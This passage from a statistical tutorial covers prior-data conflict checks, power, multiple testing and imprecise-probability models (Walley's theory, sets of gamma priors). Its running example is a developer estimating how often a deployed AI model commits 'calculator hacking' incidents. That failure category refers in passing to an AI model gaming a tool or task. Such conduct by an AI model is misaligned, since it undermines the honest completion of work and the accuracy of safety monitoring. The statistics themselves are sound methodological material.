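Unlike the posterior, the p-value depends on how the developer planned to collect the data. Suppose the developer had decided to stop at the seventh incident, which came after 20,000 turns. The posterior would be the same, but the sufficient statistic would now be the exposure, which can be surprisingly long as well as surprisingly short. The prior predictive density is the same at 20,000 turns as at 5.3 million, so the p-value also includes the probability of waiting more than 5.3 million turns. It rises from 0.0000025 to 0.0013.

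If the developer measured exposure on a logarithmic scale, the matching point would be about 30 million turns and the p-value would change again, to 0.000007, although the evidence would be the same. This invariance problem arises because a probability density depends on the scale of measurement, so a ranking of outcomes by density does too. *Weak Informativity and the Information in One Prior Relative to Another* (Evans and Jang, 2011) uses a version of the p-value that corrects for the stretching of the scale. For discrete data the corrected and uncorrected versions are equal, so a developer who fixes the window in advance and counts the incidents has nothing to correct, which is a good practical reason to do it that way. *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief* (Evans and Zheng, 2026) still recommends the 2006 test for Poisson counts in particle physics, where researchers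 look for a few new particles against a background of known ones.

Another approach measures how far the data move the analyst's beliefs. Nott, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences*, calculate the distance from prior to posterior and compare it with the distances that the prior predictive distribution would lead one to expect. One of their measures is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

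KL = ∫ log[posterior(λ)/prior(λ)] · posterior(λ) dλ

The divergence depends on the data only through the posterior, so changing the scale of measurement does not affect it. In the running example, it is 0.015 after a window without incidents, 0.064 after one incident and 2.8 after seven. Because it rises with each incident, it ranks the possible counts in the same order as before and gives the same p-value of 0.0000025.

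The methods can disagree in other cases. With a uniform prior on a failure probability, Evans and Moshonov's test never detects a conflict, because every count is equally probable in advance. A variant of the divergence test, based on the largest ratio of posterior to prior, detects one whenever the count is close to zero or to the number of trials. Seven incidents in 20,000 turns would give a p-value of 0.0008. Nott and colleagues call this behaviour strange for a uniform prior, but it may be useful for rare failures, because a uniform prior implies that we expect half of all turns to fail.

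### How often the test misses a bad forecast

Seven incidents are easy to flag because the forecast was wrong by a factor of 20. Smaller errors are much harder to detect. At the usual 5% threshold, the developer needs at least three incidents in the early window to flag a conflict, since two give a p-value of 0.053. If the true rate is five times the forecast, the expected count is 1.7, and three or more incidents appear only 24% of the time.

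| True failure rate | Flagged after 20,000 turns (3 or more) | The same, with a threshold for 20 tests (4 or more) | Flagged after 100,000 turns (6 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 (forecast correct) | 0.5% | 0.04% | 0.8% |
| 3.4 (twice the forecast) | 3% | 0.5% | 13% |
| 8.5 (five times) | 24% | 9% | 85% |
| 17 (ten times) | 66% | 44% | 99.9% |
| 35.2 (production rate) | 97% | 92% | over 99.9% |

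Seeing no flag after 20,000 turns is therefore weak evidence that the forecast was right. A window of 100,000 turns is far more informative, but the test would still usually miss a failure rate twice the forecast.

Forecasts that are too high are even harder to detect. A window without incidents has a p-value of 1, because zero is the most probable count under the prior, so this test can never detect a conflict from such a window. Even with a one-sided test for too few incidents, the developer would need about 283,000 turns without a failure to reach the 5% threshold. For a developer worried about safety, this matters less than missing a forecast that is too low, but the developer cannot use the test to correct an overly pessimistic forecast in the first weeks after release.

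Penn notes that conflict checks typically lack the power to support a yes-or-no decision, and recommends reporting an S-value alongside the p-value. The S-value is −log2(p), so an S-value of 4 means the data are as surprising as four heads in a row from a fair coin. The S-value is 4.2 for two incidents, 6.9 for three and 18.6 for seven. Reporting S-values removes the artificial divide between p-values of 0.053 and 0.009, but it doesn't add power.

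The developer can calculate the table's detection rates before release, since they depend only on the prior and the planned exposure. Evans and Zheng argue that researchers doing any Bayesian analysis should work out in advance how often their inferences will mislead them, and collect enough data to keep those errors rare. According to Penn, the US Food and Drug Administration, in its 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian trials, similarly expects sponsors to examine how their analyses perform under prior-data conflict, typically by simulation. A developer could use the calculation to decide how many turns to inspect in the first week. If 100,000 were needed, finding no conflict in 20,000 should not reassure the developer.

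### Testing 20 categories at once

OpenAI's deployment simulation covered 20 kinds of failure, and a developer would want to test all the forecasts. Even if every forecast were correct, 20 independent tests with a 5% false alarm rate would have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The problem is smaller for rare failures. Incident counts are whole numbers, so there may be no cutoff with a false alarm rate of exactly 5%, and the test has to use a stricter one. For calculator hacking, the cutoff is three or more incidents, which has a prior predictive probability of only 0.9%. If all 20 categories were like this, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 16%.

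The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. It is valid under any dependence between the tests, which helps here because one turn can count as a failure in several categories and one simulator fault can spoil several forecasts. The threshold becomes 0.0025. Seven incidents easily meet it, but three no longer do, and the chance of detecting a rate five times the forecast falls from 24% to 9%.

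A developer can also combine the 20 p-values into one. *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (Yang, Nott and Presanis, 2025) describes a method for dependent p-values called the half-Cauchy combination test. It transforms each p-value p into cot(πp/2), which is very large when p is tiny and close to zero when p is near 1, and then takes a weighted average. If calculator hacking has a p-value of 0.0000025 and the other 19 p-values are unremarkable, the combined p-value is about 0.00005, the same as Bonferroni would give. The combined test is more useful when several forecasts are each moderately wrong, as they might be if the simulator had a general fault, but it can't by itself identify which forecasts are wrong.

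Yang and colleagues developed a method for models that combine many sources of evidence, such as estimates of how severe an influenza epidemic is. They hold out one source, predict it from all the others and test whether the two agree. The test uses a score, which measures how quickly the probability of the data would rise if the analyst adjusted the prior in a chosen direction. For a single count and an adjustment to y0, the score rises with every incident, so the test would again give 0.0000025 in the running example. The advantage is that the analyst can aim the score at a particular kind of error. With 20 categories, for instance, the developer could look for a shift that affects all the tool-related failures together.

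### What to do after finding a conflict

A p-value of 0.0000025 is a strong reason to distrust the forecast, but it doesn't improve the estimate of the failure rate or explain the error. Evans and Moshonov regard collecting more data as the soundest response, because with enough data the prior stops mattering. But if incidents kept arriving at the production rate, the developer would need about 1.7 million turns before the posterior mean came within 10% of that rate.

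Evans and Moshonov suggest judging whether a conflict matters by comparing the posterior with the one from a prior that adds almost no information. If the difference is too small to affect any decision, the analyst can ignore the conflict. Here the two estimates are 4.7 and 35 per 100,000 turns, a difference too large to ignore.

The choice of prior also matters most when the prior conflicts with the data. Al-Labadi and Evans (2015) show in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* that a class of Bayesian inferences may be sensitive to the prior when there is such a conflict, but is effectively insensitive to it otherwise. Similarly, in the running example, the choice of n0 moves the posterior mean far more after seven incidents than after none. After seven incidents, the developer's answer depends mainly on how much they trusted the simulation, even though it has proved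 unreliable.

The developer could replace the prior with a weaker one. Evans and Jang define this precisely by calling a prior weakly informative relative to the original if it would produce fewer conflicts when the original was correct. An analyst can then look for a prior that would produce, say, half as many conflicts, but many priors meet such a requirement and the definition doesn't determine which one to use. Evans and Moshonov also warn that it is hard to justify adjusting a prior just to remove a conflict. A prior the developer picks after seeing seven incidents no longer represents what they knew before release. They could avoid this by building in a fallback from the start, for example by mixing the forecast with a much vaguer prior.

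A rule that replaces the prior only when the test finds a conflict would also make the estimate jump. With two incidents, the p-value is 0.053, so the developer would keep the prior and report 2.5 per 100,000 turns, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 4.9. With a third incident, they would drop the prior and report 15 per 100,000, the rate in the window alone. The count could easily differ by one by chance, so a single incident is a poor basis for a sixfold change. A set of priors can respond more gradually, because its bounds can widen as the conflict grows.

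## Walley's theory of lower and upper probabilities

An analyst who uses a set of priors has to explain what the set means and why it makes sense to update each prior separately. The statistician Peter Walley did both in his 1991 book, *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, which derives the sets of distributions from bets.

### Buying and selling prices

Suppose a ticket pays $100 if at least one calculator-hacking incident occurs in the 20,000 turns the developer will inspect this week, and nothing otherwise. De Finetti defined a person's probability for such an event by the single price at which they would either buy or sell the ticket. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, he in effect assumed that anyone unwilling to buy a bet at some price must be happy to sell it at that price. C.A.B. Smith questioned this assumption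 in 1961, and Walley built his theory on the idea that a person's highest buying price and lowest selling price can differ.

The lower prevision of a bet is the highest price a person would pay for it, and the upper prevision is the lowest price at which they would sell it. "Prevision" is de Finetti's word for an expected value. Strictly, these prices are limits, and the theory leaves open whether the person would trade at exactly those prices. For a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens, the two prices are the event's lower and upper probability.

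Say the developer would buy the $100 ticket for up to $17 and sell it for $61 or more. The lower probability of an incident this week is then 0.17 and the upper probability is 0.61. At $40 the developer would do neither. Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, gives two possible reasons for such a gap. One is indeterminacy, where the developer has too little evidence, or conflicting evidence, to prefer either side of the bet. The other is incompleteness, where the developer has a definite opinion but can't work it out precisely. If the lower and upper probabilities are equal, their shared value is an ordinary probability.

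### Avoiding sure loss and coherence

Walley's theory requires the prices to be consistent with each other. Add a second ticket that pays $100 if no incident occurs. A developer who would pay $45 for the first ticket and $60 for the second could end up spending $105 on a pair that always pays exactly $100. Prices avoid sure loss if no combination of acceptable bets has this result. Writing L(f) for the lower prevision of a bet f, the condition is that for any bets f1, …, fm,

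max over outcomes of [(f1 − L(f1)) + … + (fm − L(fm))] ≥ 0

Coherence is a stronger requirement. Suppose the developer would pay $17 for the first ticket but would sell the second only for $90 or more. Nobody can exploit these prices for a certain profit. But buying the first ticket for $17 gains $83 if there is an incident and loses $17 if there isn't. Selling the second for $83 has the same result, so the developer has in effect already accepted $83 and is inconsistent in asking for $90. Prices are coherent if no combination of the other acceptable bets implies a better price than the one stated.

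When bets can be freely added and scaled, coherence reduces to three rules:

- L(f) is at least the smallest amount that f can pay.
- L(c·f) = c·L(f) for any positive number c.
- L(f + g) ≥ L(f) + L(g).

For ordinary expectations, the last rule is an equality. Here the developer would pay at most $17 for the first ticket and $39 for the second ($100 minus the first ticket's selling price of $61). These prices add up to $56, but the two tickets together are certain to pay $100. The $44 difference equals the gap between the developer's buying and selling prices for either ticket.

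Miranda stresses that coherence is a minimum standard. It requires prices to be consistent with each other, but not to fit the evidence. A developer could set the prices at $0 and $100, or ignore the simulation when setting them, and still be coherent.

### From prices to sets of distributions

Walley proved that a lower prevision is coherent exactly when its values are the lowest expected values over some set of probability distributions. Each coherent lower prevision corresponds to one closed, convex set, where "convex" means containing every mixture of its members. For this week's ticket, the set consists of all incident probabilities from 0.17 to 0.61.

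The developer can therefore start from a set of priors and calculate the prices from it. In the running example, the set contains all gamma priors with strength n0 = 2 and a prior guess y0 between 1 and 5. The prior predictive probability of a window without incidents is 83% for y0 = 1 and 39% for y0 = 5, so the probability of at least one incident ranges from 17% to 61%, which gives the prices of $17 and $61.

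This set isn't convex, because a mixture of two gamma distributions is generally not a gamma distribution. Adding all the mixtures to the set wouldn't change the bounds, though, because the expected value under a mixture always lies between the expected values under its components.

Walley's original theory covers only bets with a limited payout. A failure rate has no upper limit, so bounding its expected value requires an extension that Troffaes and de Cooman published in 2014.

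### Updating every prior

To handle new information, Walley considers bets that can be called off. Suppose the developer can buy a ticket on an incident next week, with the money returned unless there is also an incident this week. Call this week's incident B, and let I_B be 1 if B happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the ticket f costs μ, the bet is worth I_B·(f − μ). The generalized Bayes rule sets the conditional lower prevision L(f | B) equal to the μ for which

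L(I_B·(f − μ)) = 0

For a single prior, the solution is the conditional expectation. For a set of priors, it is the lowest conditional expectation that Bayes' rule gives across the set, provided that B has a lower probability above zero. At that price, the called-off bet is exactly fair under one prior and fair or favourable under the others. Next week's ticket has the same prices as this week's, $17 and $61, if the developer again inspects 20,000 turns. Conditional on an incident this week, the prices rise to $24 and $64, because an incident makes higher failure rates more credible.

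Strictly, these are prices that the developer accepts now for a conditional bet. Walley adds a separate updating principle, under which the developer should accept the same prices after learning only that B happened.

As Bernard (2006) explains in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, Walley proved that this procedure is coherent for any set of proper priors (those whose total probability is one). The developer pays no more for each ticket than its expected value under every prior in the set, so each bet, and hence any combination of bets, has an expected value of at least zero under all of them. A combination that was certain to lose would have a negative expected value, so the developer's bets cannot include one. The other bets also cannot imply a buying price of $20 for this week's ticket, because the ticket would then have to be worth at least $20 under every prior, and it is worth $17 under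 the prior with y0 = 1.

### Whether one of the priors is true

Robust Bayesian analysts also compute bounds over sets of priors, usually as a sensitivity analysis. They assume that one prior in the set correctly expresses the available information, but that they can't tell which one. Walley's theory doesn't need a correct prior. The developer's opinion is the pair of prices, and the set is a convenient way to calculate with them.

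Working with coherent betting prices usually involves the same arithmetic as working with a set of ordinary Bayesian models. Miranda notes that the two approaches differ when there are infinitely many possible observations to condition on, because some coherent conditional prices then don't correspond to any set of Bayesian models. A developer who starts from gamma priors and updates each one never has this problem.

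The readings differ on how to narrow the bounds and on which priors belong in the set. In a sensitivity analysis, the gap between $17 and $61 reflects a true prior that the developer hasn't identified, so more careful thought might close it. On Walley's reading, the gap reflects a shortage of evidence, so only more evidence will close it. A sensitivity analysis also requires each prior to be credible by itself, whereas Walley requires only that the bounds be reasonable. His set can therefore include priors that nobody would hold, and his best-known model relies on this.

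### The imprecise Dirichlet model

Walley (1996), in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, considers someone who draws six marbles from a closed bag and gets one red. What is the chance that the next marble is red, if they knew nothing about the contents beforehand? With a uniform prior, the answer depends on how they classify the other colours. It is 2/8 if the categories are "red" and "not red", but 2/10 if there are four colours. Walley argued that the classification should make no difference, and proposed the imprecise Dirichlet model to achieve this. (The Dirichlet distribution extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes.)

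For two outcomes, the model is the set of all beta priors with a fixed strength ν and a prior guess y0 anywhere between 0 and 1. Let k be the number of failures in n uses; the literature on this model reserves the letter s for the strength. The posterior mean is (ν·y0 + k)/(n + ν), so as y0 approaches 0 and 1, the probability that the next use will fail has the bounds

k/(n + ν) and (k + ν)/(n + ν)

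The lower bound on the probability of failure is calculated by counting the prior as ν extra uses without a failure, and the upper bound by counting all ν as failures. For example, if one of six marbles drawn is red and ν = 2, the probability that the next marble is red is between 1/8 and 3/8, however many other colours there are.

In the running example, seven incidents in 20,000 turns with ν = 2 give bounds of 7/20,002 and 9/20,002, or about 35 to 45 per 100,000 turns. With no incidents, the bounds are 0 and about 10 per 100,000. Neither result uses the simulation, which is a drawback of assuming no prior information.

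These bounds cover only the expected failure rate, so they are much narrower than the full uncertainty about the rate. Each prior in the set also gives a 95% posterior interval, and after seven incidents those intervals together run from about 14 to 79 per 100,000. Nearly all of that width comes from the small number of incidents rather than the choice of prior.

### Near-ignorance and complete ignorance

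Before any data arrive, the lower and upper probabilities that the next turn fails are 0 and 1. Statisticians call these bounds vacuous because they exclude nothing. The model does restrict some other probabilities. With ν = 2, for example, the upper probability that exactly one of the first two turns fails is 1/3, while exchangeability alone would allow 1/2. By fixing ν, the analyst assumes in advance that turns tend to resemble each other, and this assumption makes it possible to learn from data.

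Augustin (2022), in *Statistics and Imprecise Probabilities*, defines near-ignorance as a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1 for the standard events of interest, but not for every event. If they were 0 and 1 for every event, they would stay there whatever the data. A completely vacuous set contains a prior that puts practically all its probability on a failure rate of 1.7 and another that puts practically all of it on 500, and no realistic count of failures will shift either prior.

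Raising ν has the same effect, but gradually. The distance between the bounds is ν/(n + ν), so ν is the number of observations needed to halve the initial imprecision. With ν = 20,000, the early window would give bounds of 17.5 per 100,000 turns and 50%, and with ν = 2 million, the upper bound would be 99%. In *The Geometry of Imprecise Inference*, Bickis describes the difficulty as choosing a set large enough to be nearly vacuous at first but not so large that it prevents learning.

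Bayesian updating cannot learn from a state of complete ignorance, though other methods can. Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, reviews one that uses neither a prior nor Bayes' theorem and is designed to control error rates over repeated use. Martin also remarks that complete ignorance is arguably rare in practice. A developer who has a simulation forecast is not completely ignorant.

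### The choice of ν

Walley suggested setting ν to 1 or 2, and statisticians have argued for each. One argument for ν = 1 is that it reproduces familiar classical results. After a window without incidents, the least favourable prior in the set has a 95% upper limit of 15 per 100,000, the same limit as the rule of three gives. With ν = 2 the limit is 24. Bernard traces the connection to a 1964 paper by Thatcher on predicting future counts. Thatcher found that one beta prior reproduces the lower confidence limits and another the upper limits, but no single prior gives both. These two priors are the extremes of Walley's model with ν = 1.

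The argument for ν = 2 is that the set should cover the priors that other statisticians use to express ignorance, such as the uniform prior, which has a strength of 2 when there are two outcomes. Bernard also found that ν = 2 was needed to cover a reasonable range of priors when estimating the mean of a quantity with many possible values. In 2006 he considered the choice of ν an open question and wanted a new principle to set an upper limit on it.

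Choosing ν = 2 instead of ν = 1 matters little for common failures but a good deal for rare ones. It raises the upper bound from 40 to 45 per 100,000 after seven incidents, and from 5 to 10 after none. The choice also affects whether the developer can say anything about the forecast. After a window without incidents, the probability that the failure rate exceeds 1.7 is between 0 and 71% with ν = 1, and between 0 and 95% with ν = 2.

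### Informative ranges for other models

Quaeghebeur and de Cooman (2005), in *Imprecise probability models for inference in exponential families*, extended Walley's construction to the many sampling models, including the Poisson, whose conjugate priors can be written in terms of y0 and n0. They fix n0 and let y0 vary over a range, here from y_low to y_high.

After s failures in exposure t, the bounds on the expected failure rate are

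(n0·y_low + s)/(n0 + t) and (n0·y_high + s)/(n0 + t)

For a failure probability, y0 can take any value between 0 and 1, as in the imprecise Dirichlet model. A Poisson rate has no natural maximum, so the analyst has to choose a limit. If y_high were infinite, the upper bound would stay infinite after any amount of data. Quaeghebeur and de Cooman concede that the choice is partly arbitrary, but expect it to be easy for anyone who knows enough to pick a sampling model. That seems optimistic for AI failures, since a developer can be confident that incidents follow a Poisson distribution without knowing how common they are. The range of 1 to 5 in the running example needed separate evidence from the errors of earlier simulations.

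| Prior strength n0 | Bounds before the window | After no incidents | After 7 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 to 5 | 0.3 to 1.7 | 23.7 to 25.0 |
| 1 | 1 to 5 | 0.8 to 4.2 | 6.7 to 10.0 |
| 2 | 1 to 5 | 0.9 to 4.5 | 4.1 to 7.7 |

A high n0 keeps the bounds close to the forecast, as it would with a single prior. It also keeps them further apart, because the initial gap halves only once the observed exposure equals n0. A developer who chose n0 = 0.1 because they distrusted the simulation would therefore get the narrowest bounds in the table.

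For a given n0, the bounds are also the same distance apart after seven incidents as after none, so the gap between them doesn't indicate a prior-data conflict. Quaeghebeur and de Cooman mention that the strength could vary too, but don't pursue it. Walley's 1991 book had already included beta models with a range for both parameters.

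## Sets of conjugate priors that widen under conflict

When an analyst fixes the prior strength n0 and lets only the prior guess vary, from yL to yU, the distance between the bounds on the expected failure rate is

n0(yU − yL)/(n0 + t)

The number of incidents, s, does not appear in this formula, so the width of the bounds cannot reveal a prior-data conflict.

Walter (2013), in *Generalized Bayesian Inference under Prior-Data Conflict*, illustrates the problem with normally distributed measurements. The analyst expects a mean between 3 and 4 and gives the prior the weight of five measurements. If ten measurements average 4, the posterior mean lies between 3.67 and 4, and the 95% intervals from all the priors together span 1.345. If they average 8, the posterior mean lies between 6.33 and 6.67, and the intervals still span 1.345.

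### A range for the strength

Walter and Augustin (2009), in *Imprecision and prior-data conflict in generalized Bayesian inference*, proposed ranges for both parameters, with n0 varying from nL to nU and y0 from yL to yU. The set of priors is a rectangle on a plot of strength against guess. The analyst still updates every prior by Bayes' rule, but the priors now differ in how much weight they give the data. This difference has little effect when the data are close to the guesses, but a large effect when they are far away.

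In their example with normally distributed measurements, Walter and Augustin vary the prior strength from 1 to 25. Ten measurements averaging 4 then give a posterior mean between 3.29 and 4, while ten averaging 8 give one between 4.43 and 7.64, a range more than four times as wide.

The idea goes back to the beta models in Walley's 1991 book. According to Walter, Walley also derived the width of the resulting bounds and, for normal data, suggested a range of prior variances, which amounts to a range of strengths. Walley named the ability to express prior-data conflict as one of the main reasons for using imprecise probability, but most later models fixed the strength. Walter and Augustin showed that Walley's result holds for every model in which the prior guess and the data combine by the usual weighted average, including the Poisson model and a form of linear regression.

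*"Strong happiness" and other properties of certain imprecise probability models* (Walter, 2010) gives an example of the benefit. One analyst expects a success probability of 0.75, with a prior strength of 8, and sees 12 successes in 16 trials. Another expects 0.25, with the same strength, and sees 16 successes in 16 trials. Both get the same posterior, with a mean of 0.75. If each analyst instead allows prior means up to 0.05 either side of the original and strengths from 1 to 8, the posterior mean ranges from 0.73 to 0.77 for the first and from 0.73 to 0.96 for the second.

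### Deriving the width

For the gamma model, the posterior mean (n0·y0 + s)/(n0 + t) can also take the form

y0 + (s − y0·t)/(n0 + t)

The quantity s − y0·t is the number of incidents beyond what the guess predicted. A higher guess raises the posterior mean, so the lower bound uses yL and the upper bound uses yU. The effect of the prior's strength depends on whether there were more or fewer incidents than predicted. If there were more, the mean rises further under a weak prior than under a strong one.

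In the running example, even the highest guess of 5 per 100,000 turns predicts only one incident in the window. Seven is more than any guess in the range predicts, so the upper bound comes from the highest guess with the lowest strength, and the lower bound from the lowest guess with the highest strength. Subtracting one from the other gives

width = nU(yU − yL)/(nU + t) + d·t(nU − nL)/((nL + t)(nU + t))

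Here d is the distance from the observed rate s/t to the nearest guess in the range, or zero if the observed rate lies inside the range. The same formula holds when the observed rate is below every guess. In that case the lower bound comes from the lowest strength and the upper bound from the highest.

The first term is the width that the strongest priors would give by themselves, and it shrinks as exposure grows, whatever the data. The second term is easier to understand in another form:

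d × [nU/(nU + t) − nL/(nL + t)]

The bracket is the weight on the prior guess under the strongest priors minus the weight under the weakest. The second term therefore multiplies the size of the conflict by the disagreement about how far to trust the prior. If either is zero, the bounds are no wider than with a fixed strength of nU.

With strengths from 0.1 to 2 and an exposure of 0.2, the two weights are 33% and 91%, a difference of 0.576. The observed rate of 35 is 30 above the highest guess, so the second term is 0.576 × 30 = 17.3. Adding the 3.6 from the first term gives a total width of 20.9.

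### Bounds for the early window

In the running example, y0 ranges from 1 to 5, based on the errors of past simulations, and n0 ranges from 0.1 to 2, based on discounts on the simulated turns. The table compares these ranges with a fixed strength of 2.

| Incidents in 20,000 turns | Observed rate per 100,000 | Posterior means with n0 = 2 | Posterior means with n0 from 0.1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
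| 0 | 0 | 0.9 to 4.5 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.4 to 5.0 | 1.4 to 5.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.8 to 5.5 | 1.8 to 8.3 |
| 3 | 15 | 2.3 to 5.9 | 2.3 to 11.7 |
| 4 | 20 | 2.7 to 6.4 | 2.7 to 15.0 |
| 7 | 35 | 4.1 to 7.7 | 4.1 to 25.0 |

After the first incident, each additional one raises the lower bound by about 0.5 and the upper bound by 3.3. This model has no threshold at which the answer jumps, unlike a rule that drops the prior once a test finds a conflict.

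After seven incidents, the posterior means range from 4.1 to 25.0, which still excludes the production rate of 35.2 that Williams and colleagues later measured. Even weaker priors would not fix this, because every posterior mean is a weighted average of a prior guess of at most 5 and the observed rate of 35, and so cannot exceed 35.

These bounds, like those from the imprecise Dirichlet model, cover only the expected rate. Combined, the 95% intervals from all the posteriors run from about 1.9 to 46, which does include 35.2. The probability that the rate is at least 35.2 ranges from almost zero to 13% across the set. If a developer published only the range of means, readers would underestimate the worst plausible rate.

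The means are also easier to calculate. The posterior mean moves in only one direction as each parameter changes, so its bounds are always at corners of the rectangle. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, a 2025 paper, uses this shortcut to avoid calculating a posterior for every prior. The shortcut can fail for intervals. After a window without incidents, the highest upper limit of any 95% interval is about 9.3 per 100,000, and it comes from a prior with n0 near 0.3. The limit is 8.4 when n0 is 0.1 and 7.8 when n0 is 2. Software therefore has to search the whole rectangle to find the interval limits.

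Intervals can also widen while the bounds on the mean narrow. This happened in a reliability example Walter describes, which used gamma priors and data that conflicted with an expert's expectations. The combined intervals grew from a length of 1.25 after two observations to 1.98 after ten. The variance of a gamma distribution is its mean divided by its strength, so a large upward revision of the mean can outweigh the gain in strength.

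### How the bounds narrow

The disagreement about weights is small when every prior outweighs the data and small again when the data outweigh every prior. For a given conflict d, it is greatest when the exposure equals the square root of nL·nU, which is about 45,000 turns in the running example. Walter and Augustin suggest treating this value as the overall strength of the prior. A developer who would otherwise choose a single n0 could choose nL and nU so that the square root of their product equals n0, as Walter and Augustin did when they replaced a strength of 5 with the range from 1 to 25.

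The next table assumes that incidents keep arriving at about 35 per 100,000 turns.

| Turns inspected | Incidents | Posterior means | Width | Combined 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 7 | 4.1 to 25.0 | 20.9 | 1.9 to 46 |
| 40,000 | 14 | 6.7 to 29.0 | 22.3 | 3.8 to 46 |
| 100,000 | 35 | 12.3 to 32.3 | 19.9 | 8.7 to 44 |
| 700,000 | 246 | 27.6 to 34.7 | 7.2 | 24 to 39 |

Doubling the window from 20,000 to 40,000 turns moves the bounds on the mean slightly further apart, because the evidence against the forecast is stronger but not yet decisive. In larger windows the bounds move closer together. The window in the last row is roughly the size of the GPT-5.4 sample in Williams and colleagues' study. There the lower bound is far above every guess, but the strongest priors still keep it about 8 below the observed rate.

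A developer can use the formula before release to plan how many turns to inspect. If the true rate were 35, it would take about 1.1 million turns to bring the width below 5. However, no number of turns guarantees a narrow result, because a Poisson rate has no maximum and the conflict between the prior and the data can therefore be arbitrarily large.

### Good news also widens the bounds

A window without incidents also conflicts with the prior, because zero is below the lowest guess of 1. The bounds go from 1 and 5 before the window to 0.3 and 4.5 after it, so the width rises from 4 to 4.2. The lower bound falls by about two thirds and the upper bound by only a tenth. This asymmetry is sensible if the developer cares about how bad the rate might be. The upper bound always uses whichever strength makes it highest, so it rises quickly after bad results and falls slowly after good ones. The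 developer would need about 388,000 turns without an incident to bring the upper bound down to the forecast of 1.7.

But the model's test for conflict is crude. In 20,000 turns, only a count of one incident gives an observed rate between 1 and 5. Even if the forecast of 1.7 were correct, 76% of such windows would contain some other number of incidents, usually none, and the formula would add some width. Walter, Augustin and Coolen (2011), in *On Prior-Data Conflict in Predictive Bernoulli Inferences*, criticise the rectangle for adding width as soon as the observed fraction leaves the range of guesses, however few the observations. They find it picky to treat seven successes in ten trials as a conflict when the highest guess was 0.6.

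Not every increase in width is therefore evidence against the forecast. For a count of zero, the second term adds only 0.6. A test based on the prior predictive distribution accounts for the variability of small counts, so it is better for deciding whether there is a conflict at all. Larger windows also reduce the problem. In 100,000 turns, any count from one to five falls within the range, and if a forecast of 1.7 is accurate, the count will fall outside the range only 19% of the time.

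### Updating more than once

An update turns the rectangular set of priors into a curved set of posteriors in which high means go with low strengths. This happens because weak priors move much closer to the observed rate than strong ones. After the seven incidents, the posterior strengths run from 0.3 to 2.2 and the means from 4.1 to 25.0, but no posterior in the set has both a mean of 25.0 and a strength of 2.2.

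A developer who records only these two ranges and uses them as the next prior adds such combinations by accident. Suppose a second window of 20,000 turns contains no incidents. Updating the original set on the combined total of seven incidents in 40,000 turns gives bounds of 3.8 and 15.0, while updating the recorded ranges on the second window gives wider bounds of 2.5 and 22.9.

Walter calls this step "rectangularization" and shows that it never narrows the bounds and often widens them. The step has no effect when both windows conflict with the prior in the same direction. If the second window also contained seven incidents, either method would give 6.7 to 29.0. A gap between the two answers can therefore indicate that the windows disagreed with each other. To estimate the rate, a developer who judges the turns exchangeable should keep the original ranges and update them on the running totals.

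### Choosing the ranges by imagining data

The lowest strength matters most in a conflict like this one. The lower bound after seven incidents is 4.1 whatever nL is, but the upper bound changes a great deal:

| Lowest strength nL | The same in turns | Upper posterior mean after 7 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5,000 | 29.0 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 25.0 |
| 0.2 | 20,000 | 20.0 |
| 0.5 | 50,000 | 13.6 |
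| 1 | 100,000 | 10.0 |

Raising nL from 0.1 to 0.5 nearly halves the upper bound, and the seven incidents can't show which value is right. The developer needs to choose the range before seeing any incidents, because afterwards it would be easy to pick the value that gives a convenient answer.

Few people have an opinion about the strength of a gamma prior, but they can say how they would react to imaginary data. In *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013) apply imprecise models to systems with redundant components, where one cause can disable more than one at once. They found strengths from 1 to 10 reasonable for estimating how often these shared failures happen.

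Walter explains how to choose such a range. To set the highest strength, the analyst asks how many single-component failures in a row would halve the upper probability of a multiple failure, in which several components fail together. To set the lowest, they ask how many multiple failures in a row would halve the lower probability of a single failure. Walter's answers are ten single failures and one multiple failure. An engineer who has just seen a multiple failure should revise their estimates quickly, but a short run of single failures is weak evidence that multiple failures don't happen.

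In a system with four components, experts expected 1.5% of failure events to involve exactly three of them, but none of 36 recorded events did. With a fixed prior strength of 2, the estimate falls to 0.08%. With strengths from 1 to 10, it ranges from 0.04% to 0.33%, which better reflects that 36 events are too few to show that triple failures almost never occur.

Similar questions work for a failure rate:

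- How many turns without an incident would halve the highest expected rate? The answer is nU. A developer who says 200,000 has chosen nU = 2.
- If incidents arrived far faster than forecast, after how many turns should the highest expected rate move halfway from the highest guess to the observed rate? The answer is nL. A developer who says 10,000 has chosen nL = 0.1.

The developer can check the second answer with an example. Four incidents in the first 10,000 turns would be an observed rate of 40 per 100,000 turns, and would raise the upper bound from 5 to 22.5. nL also controls how quickly the lower bound falls when there are no incidents, so 10,000 turns without one would halve it from 1 to 0.5. If that seems too fast, the developer needs a different prior strength for each of these two reactions, which a rectangular set of priors cannot provide.

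Troffaes and colleagues found the choice of strength less crucial for the failure rate of an individual component, because zero counts are less of a problem there. In the running example, a conflict makes the choice crucial even though the count is well above zero.

Walter, Augustin and Coolen use imaginary data to design the whole set. The analyst imagines a result that agrees with their expectations, states the bounds they would want after seeing it, and works backwards to the priors that would produce those bounds. Suppose the developer imagines two incidents in 100,000 turns and would then want bounds of 1.5 and 3. The prior guesses must range from 1.25 to 3.5 at a strength of 2, and from 0.5 to 5 at a strength of 0.5, because weaker priors move further towards the data and so have to start further apart. On a plot, the set tapers as the strength increases, and its inventors call this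 the anteater shape.

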